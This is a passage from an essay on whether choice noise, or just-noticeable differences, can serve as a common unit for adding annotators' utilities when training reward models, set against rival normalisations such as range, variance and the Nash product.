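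### The dispute over the two axioms

Argenziano and Gilboa find their axiom easier to accept than Ng's. They object that Ng counts people according to whether their gains exceed a threshold, which they feel is close to assuming the addition he wants to derive. Ng replied in 2024 that most voting methods count people, and that his axiom never counts how many JNDs anybody gains. He seems to be right about this. In the argument with four people, he uses the axiom only to separate those who noticed from those who didn't, and he gets the sum by applying it twice.

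Argenziano and Gilboa also raise a moral objection. Suppose we move one cent from Ben to Ann, and only Ann notices. Under Ng's axiom, this is an improvement, because half of this two-person society is noticeably better off and nobody is noticeably worse off. Argenziano and Gilboa find such transfers deceptive. They describe a larger scheme in which everyone gives an unnoticed cent to one person, who becomes rich. They note that the Consistency axiom doesn't justify this scheme, because the axiom applies only when the other people's bundles stay exactly the same.

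Ng answers that his axiom doesn't justify the larger scheme either, because only one person notices a gain and the axiom requires that half do. He adds that moving the single cent raises welfare under Argenziano and Gilboa's own function. A gain of one JND exceeds a loss of a fraction of a JND, whichever axiom the sum is derived from. If the sum includes fractions of a JND, it counts unnoticed losses. A million donors who each lose a thousandth of a JND lose a thousand JNDs in total.

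Ng shows that his rule is the same as Argenziano and Gilboa's, although he calls his unweighted utilitarianism and they call theirs weighted. If Ann's JND is 1 on some scale and Ben's is 4, Argenziano and Gilboa divide Ben's utility by 4 when they add it to Ann's. Ng divides it by 4 beforehand, by defining everyone's unit as one JND, and then adds without weights. He thanks Argenziano and Gilboa for confirming that his paper clarifies how the results relate. Although every JND gets equal weight, someone who can tell many options apart has more JNDs at stake and so has more effect on the total.

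### From thresholds to Bradley-Terry scores

None of these economists had reward models in mind, but their rule turns out to be a familiar calculation. Psychologists usually define the JND as the difference that a person detects 75% of the time. Setting annotator i's Bradley-Terry probability of picking A over B to 0.75 gives

(u_i(A) − u_i(B)) / s_i = ln(0.75 / 0.25) = ln 3 ≈ 1.10,

so the JND is δ_i = s_i · ln 3. Argenziano and Gilboa's rule divides each person's utility by δ_i before adding. Since u_i / s_i is the scaled utility v_i, the social total becomes

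Σ_i u_i / δ_i = (1 / ln 3) · Σ_i v_i.

The factor 1 / ln 3 is the same for everyone, so it can't change which response has the higher total. A developer therefore applies Edgeworth's rule by fitting a separate Bradley-Terry model to each annotator, with the noise scale set to 1 as usual, and adding up the scores. Ann's gap of 2.94 is 2.68 JNDs and Ben's gap of 0.85 is 0.77 JNDs, so A wins by 1.91 JNDs.

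The choice of 75% does not affect the ranking. At a threshold of 90%, the JND would be s_i · ln 9, exactly twice as large, and every count would halve. This assumes that the logistic curve describes everyone's errors. If Ann's errors followed one curve and Ben's another, the ratio between their JNDs would depend on the percentage chosen.

Edgeworth's principle can be a modelling convention in a paper on reward learning. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) gives each annotator their own utility function but uses one noise scale, τ, for all of them. Everyone's JND then has the same size in utility, τ · ln 3, so adding utilities is equivalent to counting JNDs. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) uses a different convention, fixing the scale by making each person's reward weights add up to 1. Adding utilities on that scale would generally give different totals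 from Edgeworth's.

Ordinary reward-model training pools everybody's choices, so it doesn't follow Edgeworth's rule. Fitting each annotator separately requires far more data per person, and developers can rarely measure one annotator's threshold directly because annotators seldom repeat a comparison.

### When everybody gets the same response

Argenziano and Gilboa's axiom covers comparisons between allocations that differ in only one person's bundle, as when one driver gets a parking space. It doesn't apply directly to a developer's choice to train a chatbot to give response A instead of B, because that choice changes what both Ann and Ben get.

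It can still apply indirectly if we imagine a chatbot that could answer Ann and Ben differently. Suppose both start with B. Switching only Ann to A raises her utility by 2.68 JNDs, and then switching Ben as well lowers his by 0.77. The formula in Theorem 1 covers only whole numbers of JNDs, but a gain of two and a loss of one would already leave society one JND better off. Ann gains more than two and Ben loses less than one, so society prefers that both receive A.

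This reasoning requires what Ng calls the "classical-private simplification", in which no public goods vary and nobody cares what other people receive. That may be close enough to true for a recipe or the tone of an email. It fails if Ann cares what the chatbot tells Ben about vaccines or an election, because changing Ben's response then changes her utility too. The theorem also assumes that bundles vary continuously and that for every bundle there is another that is noticeably better. But the candidate responses to a prompt are a short list of texts, and there may be no response noticeably better than the best one.

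Ng suggests repairing the axiom by holding other people's utility levels fixed instead of their bundles. The utilitarian result then extends to public goods, but he concedes that one can no longer claim that consumer data alone suffice. For a shared response, the repaired axiom would need two texts that differ in utility for Ann but for no one else. Under the Bradley-Terry model, repeated choices could in principle identify such a pair, since everyone else would pick each text 50% of the time. But such a pair may not exist when hundreds of annotators differ in taste.

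Ng's own axiom fits shared responses better. It compares whole social states, so an option can be a private bundle or a text that everyone reads. With the threshold at 75%, Ann counts as preferring A, and Ben, who picks B only 70% of the time, doesn't count as having a preference. Half the population prefers A and nobody prefers B, so the axiom selects A.

But at a threshold of 65%, Ben does prefer B, so the axiom doesn't rank A and B. The total number of JNDs favours A at either threshold, but deriving that ranking from the axiom requires a chain of intermediate options like the one with Ann, Ben, Cara and Dev. Each link has to raise one half of the group and lower the other half by just under a JND. An experimenter could arrange this by handing out sugar or money, but a set of chatbot responses may not contain the necessary texts.

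The axiom also overrides people who don't notice their losses, which matters more when changes come in a series. Suppose a developer updates a chatbot ten times. Each update makes the same 60% of users better off by slightly more than one JND and the other 40% worse off by 0.9 JNDs. The axiom approves every update. By the end, each user in the 40% has lost nine JNDs and would easily tell the last version from the first. A utilitarian can answer that each user in the majority has gained more than ten JNDs, so the total is higher. That answer will not satisfy anyone who shares Argenziano and Gilboa's worry about deception, because no single update made the minority's loss large enough to complain about.

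Applying the axiom would also require knowing which annotators noticed a difference. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) notes that earlier preference datasets leave out ties, and assumes that annotators who see no difference pick at random when forced to choose. A label from someone who saw no difference then looks the same as a label from someone with a strong preference. A "no difference" button would help, although annotators might differ in how readily they press it.

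### The wine connoisseur

Counting JNDs can also give results that Argenziano and Gilboa themselves call counter-intuitive, "if not blatantly outrageous". In their example, two bottles of wine, one exquisite and one ordinary, are to be shared between a connoisseur, who finds many noticeable steps between the wines, and someone who can barely tell them apart. Edgeworth's rule gives the exquisite bottle to the connoisseur. But the connoisseur may have developed a refined palate by being rich enough to drink good wine for years, in which case the rule would favor someone who was already better off.

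Argenziano and Gilboa reply that the example seems unfair because we assume that the other person could learn. They add a second period to the model. A person's utility from good wine in that period is

[A_i + B_i(1 − e^(−w))] · ln(1 + w′),

where w is the amount of good wine drunk in the first period and w′ the amount drunk in the second. A_i is the person's initial sensitivity, and B_i is how much taste the person can acquire. Giving the beginner some good wine early costs JNDs now but produces more of them later, when society has two people who can enjoy it. They argue that maximising the total would therefore require educating the beginner's palate.

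Whether giving the beginner good wine raises the total depends on the numbers. Suppose there are two units of good wine in each period, the connoisseur has A = 1 and can learn nothing more, and the beginner has A = 0. If the beginner's B is 1, the total is highest, at 2.20 JNDs, when the connoisseur gets all the good wine in both periods. If B is 5, giving the beginner a quarter of the first period's good wine and dividing the second period's optimally raises the total to 3.13 JNDs. Argenziano and Gilboa say that more periods strengthen the case for teaching, which is plausible. But someone who learns slowly or has little time left still gets the ordinary wine, and it is not obvious that this is any fairer.

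An annotator who reliably distinguishes two drafts of a poem that look alike to most readers is like the connoisseur. Adding up scaled utilities gives that annotator's taste in poems more weight than anyone else's. The reply about acquired taste would support showing other readers better poems so that they learn to appreciate them, but we can't tell who would learn to do so if all the choices were collected at one time.

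### Comparing preferences and deciding between them

The case for JNDs combines two claims that need different support. The first is that the comparison is meaningful, because "Ann prefers A by 2.68 JNDs and Ben prefers B by 0.77" is a statement about choices that an experiment could confirm or refute. The second is that a developer ought to act on the comparison. Argenziano and Gilboa distinguish the two claims, writing that a stronger preference, measured in JNDs, doesn't mean that society should side with the person who has it, since other welfare functions could give the other person more weight. If Ben were much worse off than Ann, a developer could accept both figures, count each of Ben's JNDs four times, and choose B by 3.08 to 2.68.

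There are other candidates for a shared unit besides the JND. In *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, Caradonna and Raines (2026) construct units from people's rankings of outcomes, without using choice noise. Their units generalise the idea of a good that adds the same amount to everyone's utility with each extra unit, and they cover both public and private allocations. A group's preferences may admit several such units, and the social ranking obtained by adding up utilities generally depends on which unit is used. Choosing among them takes further economic or moral considerations. Choosing the JND over any of them does too, and Ng's majority criterion and the Consistency axiom have to supply those considerations.

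Edgeworth's conclusions show how much depends on this choice. He compared distributing wealth to distributing fuel among engines of different efficiency, and argued that people with more capacity for pleasure should receive more of the means to it. *Edgeworth's exact and naturally weighted evolutionary utilitarianism* (2025) describes how he built this capacity into the function that represented each individual. He attributed greater capacity to aristocrats and men, and used this to justify their privileges. He also suggested giving extra votes to people with more capacity for happiness, and urged caution about the principle that every man and every woman should count for one.

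He had no measurements of anyone's capacity, so his ranking of classes and sexes was prejudice. Measuring JNDs would have corrected the ranking, but the rule would still give more to whoever was more sensitive. In a sum of Bradley-Terry scores, that person is the annotator with the least noise relative to their utilities. An annotator who picks A 99.9% of the time has log-odds of 6.9, enough to outweigh eight people who, like Ben, pick B 70% of the time.

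## The view that choice noise reflects attention, skill and difficulty

Sceptics of Edgeworth's unit hold that choice noise measures how well a person tells two options apart, which doesn't necessarily match how much is at stake for that person. The annotator who outweighs eight people like Ben doesn't necessarily care about the answer more than they do. She may read faster, have slept better, or know the subject well enough to find this pair easy. Argenziano and Gilboa concede part of this with their example of a wine connoisseur, whose fine palate may come from years of practice.

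### Inscrutable minds

In 1871, eight years before Edgeworth proposed his unit, the economist William Stanley Jevons gave the classic argument against comparing different people's feelings. If one mind were a thousand times more susceptible than another, he wrote, but "in a like ratio in all directions", nobody could ever discover the difference. He concluded that "Every mind is thus inscrutable to every other mind". Narens and Luce (1983) quote the passage at length in *How We May Have Been Misled into Believing in the Interpersonal Comparability*.

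In the Bradley-Terry formula, Jevons's proviso means multiplying a person's utilities and noise scale by the same number k, which leaves every choice probability unchanged. A follower of Edgeworth would say that the noise need not grow with the utilities. If Ann felt everything a thousand times more strongly but her errors stayed the same size, she would almost never pick the worse option, and an observer would notice. So Jevons's argument defeats the noise-based unit only if people who feel more also make larger errors, which depends on where the errors come from.

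Research on perception gives some reason to think that errors grow with the quantities involved. *Pairwise Attribute Normalization*, a 2019 paper on how the brain encodes the options in a choice, describes a mechanism called normalization, in which neurons represent a quantity relative to others. This lets people tell one dollar from two and also one million dollars from two million. In the simplest version, the brain divides each amount by the sum of both, so the signals are 1/3 and 2/3 in either case. If the signals are equally noisy, people will make the same proportion of mistakes with the dollars as with the millions. The evidence concerns quantities such as money and may not apply to essays or recipes. Where normalization operates, how consistently a person chooses depends on the ratio between the two options and is very weak evidence of how much is at stake.

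A year after his paper on semi-orders, Luce explained with Howard Raiffa in *Games and Decisions* (1957) why utilities are hard to compare between people. They imagined two isolated people, each with a measuring stick marked in its own units. Neither can interpret the other's measurements until both have measured a common object, and utility seems to lack one. The just-noticeable difference (JND) can't be assumed to be one, because each person measures it with their own stick and their choices don't show whether Ann's JND is the same size as Ben's.

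### How agreement could mislead

People nevertheless compare utilities every day, and often agree about the result. The economist I. M. D. Little, whom Narens and Luce quote, thought that when we judge from people's behaviour that one is miserable and another happy, only someone who doubted the existence of other minds could deny that we are stating facts. Narens and Luce accept that couples make these comparisons more or less successfully, as when one spouse gives something up because "It means more to my spouse than it does to me". But they show that people can agree completely even if their agreement isn't based on any true comparison.

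In Narens and Luce's model, each person has a utility function and a guess about the other's. Suppose Ann takes Ben's utility to be three times the number on his own scale, and Ben takes Ann's to be a third of the number on hers. Ann thinks her outcome matters more whenever u_Ann > 3 · u_Ben. Ben thinks so whenever u_Ann / 3 > u_Ben, which is the same condition, so they always agree. They would also always agree if the factor were 30 or 0.3 instead of 3. More generally, Narens and Luce prove that the two always agree if Ann's model of Ben is g(u_Ben) and Ben's model of Ann is the inverse of g applied to u_Ann, for any strictly increasing function g.

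They then suppose that Ann and Ben also agree about which combinations of outcomes are jointly better for the two of them, and that each judges this by adding the two utilities. In that case, the function g must be a straight line, but its slope can still be any positive number. A utilitarian needs to know this slope, because it is the exchange rate between Ann's unit of utility and Ben's.

Narens and Luce suspect that couples arrive at an exchange rate through their shared history. One partner may adopt the other's view. They also built a more elaborate model, for finite sets of outcomes, in which two people adjust to each other and the rate they settle on depends on the order of their experiences. They propose a test with three people. If Ann and Ben have settled on a factor of 3, and Ben and Cara on a factor of 2, then Ann and Cara should settle on 6 without consulting Ben. Narens and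 Luce predicted that independently formed pairs would fail this test, but they didn't run it. They appeal to the common experience of introducing two friends who should get on but don't, which is thin evidence because friends can clash for many reasons.

A sum of scaled utilities would pass the test automatically, because any method that gives each person a single number passes, even if the numbers are arbitrary. For example, if Ann's gap is 3.5 times Ben's and Ben's is twice Cara's, then Ann's is 7 times Cara's. If a developer instead asked annotators which of them felt more strongly, the annotators might agree with one another, and even with the log-odds, because they had learned the same convention during training.

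### Paris, Rome and a dollar

Suppose a traveller can't decide between a free trip to Paris and a free trip to Rome, and picks each half the time. She will always choose Paris with an extra dollar over Paris without it, but if she is offered Rome or Paris with the dollar, she will still pick each about half the time. The psychologist Amos Tversky used this example in 1972, building on an earlier one by the statistician L. J. Savage.

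No Bradley-Terry scores fit the traveller's choices. If "every time" means 99.9%, Paris with the dollar scores 6.9 higher than Paris in scaled utility. Paris and Rome have equal scores, so Paris with the dollar should also score 6.9 higher than Rome, and she should choose it over Rome 99.9% of the time. She is certain of her choice between Paris with the dollar and Paris even though the difference is only one dollar. Her hesitation between Paris and Rome doesn't mean that she values them exactly equally, because then an extra dollar would settle her choice.

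Counting JNDs fails here as well. Suppose she also takes two dollars over one every time, and remains torn between Rome and Paris even when Paris comes with two dollars. If her threshold is δ, each dollar must add more than δ to her utility, so Paris with two dollars is more than 2δ above plain Paris. But Rome must be within δ of both Paris options, so they can differ by at most 2δ. This is a contradiction, so no semi-order with a constant threshold can describe her choices.

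Tversky and J. Edward Russo had studied the general problem in 1969. They had people compare the sizes of geometric figures and found that similar figures were easier to tell apart by size. They also proved that if choice probabilities depend only on one fixed score per option, any third option must beat two tied options equally often. The Paris example breaks this rule, because Paris with the dollar beats Paris every time but beats Rome only half the time, although Paris and Rome are tied.

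The model by He and Natenzon, with its varying degrees of differentiation, is one response to this. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (Cassidy Shubatt and Jeffrey Yang, 2024) offers a simple formula. It divides the overall difference in value between two options by the sum of the absolute differences on each attribute, and assumes that people choose more reliably when this ratio is higher. Suppose one answer is better by 5 on advice and worse by 3 on tone. The overall difference is 2, the absolute differences sum to 8, and the ratio is 0.25. If another pair differs only in a spelling worth 0.1, both figures are 0.1 and the ratio is 1, the highest possible. Under this assumption, people will choose the better answer more often in the second pair, even though the difference in value is a twentieth as large.

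This can reverse a comparison between people. Suppose responses A and B are two diet plans. Ann will never follow either, but she dislikes the American spelling in B and picks A 95% of the time. Ben has kidney disease, and B is much safer for him. He has to weigh several nutrients against each other to see this, so he picks B only 70% of the time. These are the same percentages as before, so a sum of log-odds still favours A, even though Ben has far more at stake than Ann.

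In this example, neither annotator is noisy in general. Ann might be as erratic as Ben if she had to follow the diet, and Ben might be as reliable as Ann about spelling. Correctly estimating each person's overall noise scale would therefore not fix the comparison. The developer would need to know how hard this pair was for each of them.

### How long people deliberate

The random utility model gives no account of what happens while someone is making up her mind. Psychologists often use the drift-diffusion model for this, which Roger Ratcliff introduced in 1978 to explain how people retrieve memories. A running total of evidence starts at zero. At each moment it moves by a steady amount, the drift d, towards the better option, plus a random amount whose size is σ. The person chooses A when the total reaches +a and B when it reaches −a. The probability of choosing A is then

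P(A over B) = logistic(2 · a · d / σ²).

If the drift is proportional to the difference in utility, so that d = c · (u(A) − u(B)), this is the Bradley-Terry formula with a noise scale of

s = σ² / (2 · a · c).

The noise scale now depends on three quantities. The boundary a is how much evidence the person requires before answering, c is how efficiently she turns a difference in utility into evidence, and σ is how erratic that evidence is. Skill and attention affect c and σ, and patience affects a, but none of these quantities measures what she stands to gain.

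Suppose a deadline makes Ann demand half as much evidence as before. Her log-odds fall from 2.94 to 1.47, so she picks A 81% of the time. Under the model, she also decides in about a third of the time, excluding reading time. If Ben demands twice as much evidence, his log-odds double to 1.69, so he picks B 84% of the time and takes about three and a half times as long. The sum of their log-odds shifts from favouring A by 2.09 to favouring B by 0.22, even though neither person's utilities have changed.

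Response times can correct for differences in patience. Let σ be 1 for both annotators, and suppose that Ann takes six seconds on average and reaches 95% accuracy, while Ben takes one second and reaches 70%. The formulas for accuracy and average time together give Ann a boundary of 3.13 and a drift of 0.47, and Ben a boundary of 1.03 and a drift of 0.41. Ann's preference looked three and a half times as strong as Ben's from their choices alone, but after the correction it is only about 14% stronger, because most of the difference came from Ben's haste.

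The drift still can't be read as utility. A drift of 0.41 could mean that Ben has little at stake but reads well, or that he has a lot at stake but reads badly. We also assumed that their evidence is equally erratic when we set σ to 1 for both. The unit problem has therefore moved from the noise scale to c and σ.

In *Time will tell* (2021), Carlos Alós-Ferrer, Ernst Fehr and Nick Netzer went further without using the drift-diffusion formulas. They assume that a person answers faster when the momentary difference between her impressions of the options is larger. An analyst can then use the distribution of response times to infer which option she prefers, without assuming a shape for the noise.

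If the noise is symmetric, response times also show which of Ann's preferences is stronger. Suppose she picks A 95% of the time. Her impression falls on the wrong side of zero in the other 5%, so by symmetry it exceeds twice her utility gap in 5% as well. Those trials are the fastest 5.3% of her choices of A (5 out of 95), and the slowest of them shows how long she takes when her impression is exactly twice the gap. If the corresponding time for another pair is shorter, her gap there is larger. This works because the link between Ann's impressions and her speed stays the same from pair to pair, but Ben's link may be different.

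In *Happy Times* (2023), Shuo Liu and Nick Netzer used response times to compare happiness between people. Two people who both tick "happy" in a survey may differ in how happy they are, so conventional analysis assumes a distribution of happiness. In an online survey experiment, Liu and Netzer confirmed that people whose happiness lies further from the boundary between two answers respond faster. They then used response times to test the usual distributional assumptions and rejected some of them, although the conventional models' qualitative results still held. But to conclude that one group is happier than another, an analyst has to assume that equal distances from the boundary produce equal speeds in both groups, at least after correcting for how fast people answer in general.

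Kaufmann and colleagues avoid that assumption because they never compare one annotator's response times with another's, but they warn that a task's complexity can also distort the times. In their tests of response times, a computer generated the choices and times from known utilities, in two versions with an error rate of about 8%, and multiplied each group's times by a random factor to imitate fast and slow annotators. These tests therefore don't show how well the method works with real annotators' hesitation. Their tests on language data used agreement among annotators instead of response times.

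### Annotators who contradict themselves

If inconsistent answers came mainly from weak preferences, annotators should be most consistent on the questions they care about. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, measured how much a person's ratings differ when the question is the same or nearly the same. They used two datasets whose scales run to 100: PRISM, in which people rate chatbots' replies, and PluriHarms, in which they rate how harmful a prompt is. Both collect ratings of single items, so the results bear only indirectly on pairwise choices.

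Ghafouri and colleagues counted two ratings of similar items as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs of ratings (20%) were inconsistent, and in PluriHarms, 240 of 673 (36%) were. The median PRISM annotator, however, was inconsistent on 56% of their own pairs. This is compatible with the overall PRISM rate of 20% only if the annotators who contributed the most pairs were much more consistent than the rest.

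The inconsistent PRISM ratings included 44 cases in which someone rated an identical reply to the same prompt more than once. Ghafouri and colleagues attributed 25 of these (57%) to non-attitudes, meaning answers people give because the task requires one, even though they have no opinion. For example, one annotator scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers classed another 14 cases (32%) as constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever seems relevant. One annotator gave a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 once and 54 another time, perhaps seeing it first as balanced and later as evasive. The classification depends partly on the prompt's topic, so it isn't independent evidence that trivial prompts produce non-attitudes.

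Wording also affected the ratings. In PluriHarms, harm ratings differed by more than 30 points in 17% of 281 comparisons between prompts with the same meaning. One annotator rated a request for instructions on overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls 100 for harm, and rated a reworded version of the request 0. The annotator's concern about the reactor is unlikely to have changed with the wording.

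The greeting example fits Edgeworth's view quite well, since someone with nothing at stake ought to answer erratically, but the reactor example does not. A random utility model would treat both as noise, because it cannot distinguish an annotator who doesn't care from one who cares but responds to the phrasing. Ghafouri and colleagues allow that a random utility reading is often right for constructed preferences. They say that someone who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, and that training on it can be defensible. They object to treating every kind of inconsistency this way.

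Annotators' consistency was also related to their opinions. PluriHarms annotators who were more consistent than the median rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average, and the correlation between an annotator's inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority's verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of prompts. People who feel strongly about harm may answer more consistently for that reason, which would support the noise-based unit. But the scale alone could produce the same pattern, because someone who rates nearly everything between 90 and 100 can't contradict herself by 15 points.

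Carelessness doesn't seem to explain all of the noise in annotators' choices. Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistencies persisted among annotators who passed attention checks, and that demographic, ideological, psychological and behavioural traits predicted little of the variation. A developer therefore couldn't remove the inconsistencies by screening annotators for these traits. The traits also don't include a direct measure of how much each question mattered to the annotator, which one would need to distinguish strong feeling from consistent rating.

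### Judging quality and having something at stake

Annotators are often paid to apply somebody else's standard. For InstructGPT, OpenAI selected about 40 contractors, partly by how closely their rankings agreed with its researchers' rankings, and gave them written instructions. A contractor who follows such instructions may choose a response she finds dull. Her label then expresses her judgment that the response is good by that standard, and may not reflect her own welfare at all.

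If there is a correct answer to which response is better, u_i is annotator i's estimate of a response's quality and s_i is how inaccurate that estimate tends to be. Halpern and colleagues note that methods that assume a correct answer have worked well on tasks where evaluators largely agree. Some training methods give unreliable annotators less weight, which also makes sense for such tasks.

This view leads to the same arithmetic as Edgeworth's rule. Suppose that one of two responses is correct, that each is equally likely to be the correct one before anyone votes, and that annotators make mistakes independently. A vote for A from someone who is right 95% of the time multiplies the odds in favour of A by 95/5. A vote for B from someone who is right 70% of the time multiplies them by 30/70. In logarithms, we add 2.94 and subtract 0.85, which gives A an 89% chance of being correct. This is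 the same sum of log-odds as for Ann and Ben, but here it measures only which response is likely to be correct. If a reward model that weights annotators by reliability works well, that may be because it finds correct answers, so its success wouldn't show that it compares welfare.

On a question about medication, a retired nurse might pick the better of two answers almost every time, while a patient who takes the drug does so only 60% of the time. The patient's choices are noisier because the subject is unfamiliar, even though the patient has more to lose. Someone looking for the correct answer should therefore listen to the nurse, but someone adding up gains and losses should give most of the weight to the patient.

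Annotators who answer consistently may still be applying different standards. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator and emotionally supportive to another. Each could repeat their own answers every time, so asking the questions again wouldn't reveal the difference.

### When noise could still serve as a proxy

Defenders of the noise-based unit can accept all these causes and still say that noise carries information about stakes. People usually concentrate harder when more depends on the outcome. Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay made this precise in 2015 with a model in which attention has a cost. A person starts out with no reason to favour one option over the other and decides how much to find out before choosing. If each unit of information costs her λ (lambda), her best strategy produces

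P(A over B) = logistic((u(A) − u(B)) / λ).

In this model, λ, the utility a person gives up to process a unit of information, takes the place of the noise scale. If Ann's stakes double while her λ stays the same, her log-odds double too, as Edgeworth's followers would want. Her 2.94 then means that her gain is 2.94 times her λ. Comparing her with Ben requires that they have the same λ, and his may be higher if he is tired or reading in his second language. The model also assumes that the person choosing will be affected by the result. A paid annotator who won't use the chatbot has the same wage at stake whether the responses concern spelling or kidney disease.

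A developer could try to measure the other causes and remove their effects. Response times would help measure patience. For skill and attention, the developer could give everyone the same set of uncontroversial pairs and compare their log-odds. If Ann's were four times as large as Ben's on these pairs, the developer might conclude that Ben's noise scale was four times hers and multiply his log-odds by four, which would be enough for B to win. But this works only if Ann and Ben have the same amount at stake in the uncontroversial pairs, and if the ratio between their noise scales is the same for the disputed pair. Checking the first condition already requires comparing utility between people, which is what the developer was trying to make possible. The diet plans show how the second can fail.

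Richer statistical models can add parameters for each annotator and each item. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that such models are available, but think different kinds of response need different treatment. If someone has no opinion about greetings, a parameter can describe how erratic their ratings of "Hello" are, but it can't turn those ratings into evidence of an opinion.

Averaging asks for less information about individuals. Suppose there is a true common unit, that g_i is person i's gain from A in that unit (negative for a loss), and that everyone's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model with noise scale s_i. Then, across the population,

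average of g_i / s_i = (average of g_i) × (average of 1 / s_i) + covariance of g_i and 1 / s_i.

The left side is the average log-odds. If gains are uncorrelated with 1 / s_i, the covariance is zero and the average log-odds has the same sign as the average gain. With a large population, a developer could then reliably learn which response does more good in total, even though noise would be an unreliable basis for comparing any two people, such as Ann's gain with Ben's loss.

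The condition is demanding because noise has to be unrelated to which response people prefer. Suppose 1,000 people gain 1 unit each from response A and have a noise scale of 1, while another 1,000 lose 1.2 units each and have a noise scale of 1.5. Each person's log-odds of choosing A are 1 in the first group and −0.8 in the second, so the sum favours A by 200, although A does 200 units more harm than good. This could happen if the people who lose from A are less educated, more hurried or more likely to read English as a second language, all of which may well affect both what people want from a chatbot and how accurately they choose. Adding more people of the same two kinds would make the wrong answer look more certain. In the PluriHarms data, the steadier annotators also had stricter views about harm, which gives some reason for concern.

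To test whether the condition holds, a researcher would have to compare annotators' log-odds with a measure of stakes that didn't come from their choices. This might be the days each person later spent in hospital for the diet plans, or the money each person gained or lost for financial advice. The researcher could then find that noisy annotators have less at stake, or that they have just as much at stake and find the choice harder. But the stakes would still be measured in days and pounds, and £100 matters more to someone who is short of money, so the researcher would also have to decide how much each person's day or pound should count.

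## The view that a common unit must be added from outside the choices

Many economists think that comparing people's gains requires a common unit from outside their choices. Caradonna and Raines describe a "broad consensus" that any systematic comparison has to use normative judgments from outside. People who hold this view can still accept that comparisons are worth making. They think choices reveal each person's utility gaps only up to a multiplier, and that an assumption, a moral norm or an outside measure such as money has to supply the multipliers.

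Changing the multipliers can change which response is selected. Suppose Ann and Ben judge three new responses, and we set each person's scaled utility for their least preferred response to 0. Ann's scaled utilities are 3 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C, and Ben's are 0 for A, 1 for B and 0.5 for C. Ann picks A over B 88% of the time, and Ben picks B over A 73% of the time.

| Rule | A | B | C | Response chosen |
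|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal noise units: add the scaled utilities | 3 | 2 | 0.5 | A |
| Equal ranges: stretch each person's scale to run from 0 to 1, then add | 1 | 1.33 | 0.5 | B |
| Equal variance: divide by each person's standard deviation, then add | 2.41 | 3.25 | 1.22 | B |
| Nash product: multiply the gains over each person's worst response | 0 | 1 | 0 | B |

Only the first rule depends on how noisy each person's choices are. If Ben were tired and his noise scale doubled, his scaled utilities would halve, but so would their range and standard deviation, so his normalised scores would stay the same. The products would also halve, but B would still have the highest. The other rules avoid the objection that noise reflects attention and skill, because they use only the ratios between one person's gaps, which can be identified from choices. But each needs a premise about how much people's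 preferences should count.

### Where Harsanyi's weights come from

John Harsanyi's theorem of 1955, which *The Sign Estimator* uses to justify adding up users' utilities, may seem to make such a premise unnecessary. It concludes that social welfare has the form

W = Σ_i w_i · u_i + constant,

where u_i is person i's utility for gambles. If people and society all maximise expected utility, an even chance of two outcomes lies exactly halfway between them on each person's scale and on society's. If society is also indifferent whenever everyone else is, W can depend only on the individual utilities. A function of those utilities that preserves halfway points, and every other mixture, has to be a weighted sum.

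A person's weight has meaning only relative to the scale of their utilities. If we double every number on Ben's scale and halve his weight, W stays the same. Giving everyone an equal weight therefore treats people symmetrically only if somebody has already put their utilities on one scale.

We could infer the weights from a social ranking, but this doesn't help a developer who is trying to find that ranking. For example, suppose that Ann's and Ben's scaled utilities also describe their choices between gambles, and that society is indifferent between A and B. Ann's gain of 2 from A must then balance Ben's loss of 1, so Ben's weight is twice Ann's.

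### Equal ranges and equal variances

Relative utilitarianism, for which Dhillon and Mertens proposed axioms in 1999, sets the weights so that each person's utility runs from 0 for the worst option to 1 for the best. Nobody can contribute more than 1 to the total, so an annotator with very little noise can no longer outweigh eight others.

The rule also removes real differences in how much people care. If Ben would be almost equally happy with any of the three responses, stretching his scale makes his mild preference count as much as a strong one. If he has no preference, his estimated range is just sampling error, and the rule stretches that error to the full scale.

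Each person's range also depends on which responses the developer includes. Suppose we add a response, D, with a scaled utility of 0 for Ann and −3 for Ben. Ben's range grows from 1 to 4, so his preference for B over A shrinks from 1 to 0.25, while Ann's preference for A over B stays at 0.67. The rule now picks A, although neither person wants D or has changed their mind about A or B. The verdict under equal variance also switches to A.

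Hall, Zhang and colleagues give a similar example in *Welfarist Control Design* (2026), for automated systems that share out resources such as grid capacity. Two options tie when each person's costs are divided by their range, and changing only the costs of a third option breaks the tie. They object that dividing by the range lets someone manipulate the ranking of two options by altering how people evaluate an irrelevant one. A developer could fix the list of options in advance, but a chatbot could write countless answers to any prompt, and the worst of them would set the range.

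If the list has only two responses, as it usually does in preference data, both rules reduce to counting votes. Each person's preferred response gets 1 and the other gets 0, however strong the preference. Dividing by the standard deviation also gives everyone the same gap between the two responses.

To keep some information about strength, a developer would have to set each person's range across many prompts. Suppose Ann has a gap of 1 on each of ten prompts, while Ben has a gap of 1 on one of them and doesn't care about the rest. Over all possible answers to the ten prompts, Ann's range is 10 and Ben's is 1. Scaling both ranges to the same size makes Ben's preference count ten times as much as Ann's on the prompt they both care about. The rule in effect gives everyone the same number of points to spread over their concerns. This is fair if people have equal amounts at stake overall, but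 Ben may have little use for the chatbot.

Ratings are commonly rescaled to give each person equal variance, because one person may use all of a 100-point scale while another stays between 60 and 80. *PEBS* (2026) treats such differences as differences in calibration and proposes correcting them for each annotator. This makes sense if both people feel equally strongly and only use the scale differently. But someone who rates every response between 60 and 80 may think the responses are about equally good, and the ratings alone are not enough to tell which is true.

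### Multiplying gains over a baseline

The Nash product, which Kaneko and Nakamura studied as a social welfare function in 1979, needs no multipliers for individual scales. It is the product of everyone's gains over a baseline, and the best option is the one with the highest product. Tripling Ben's utilities triples the product for every option, so the ranking stays the same.

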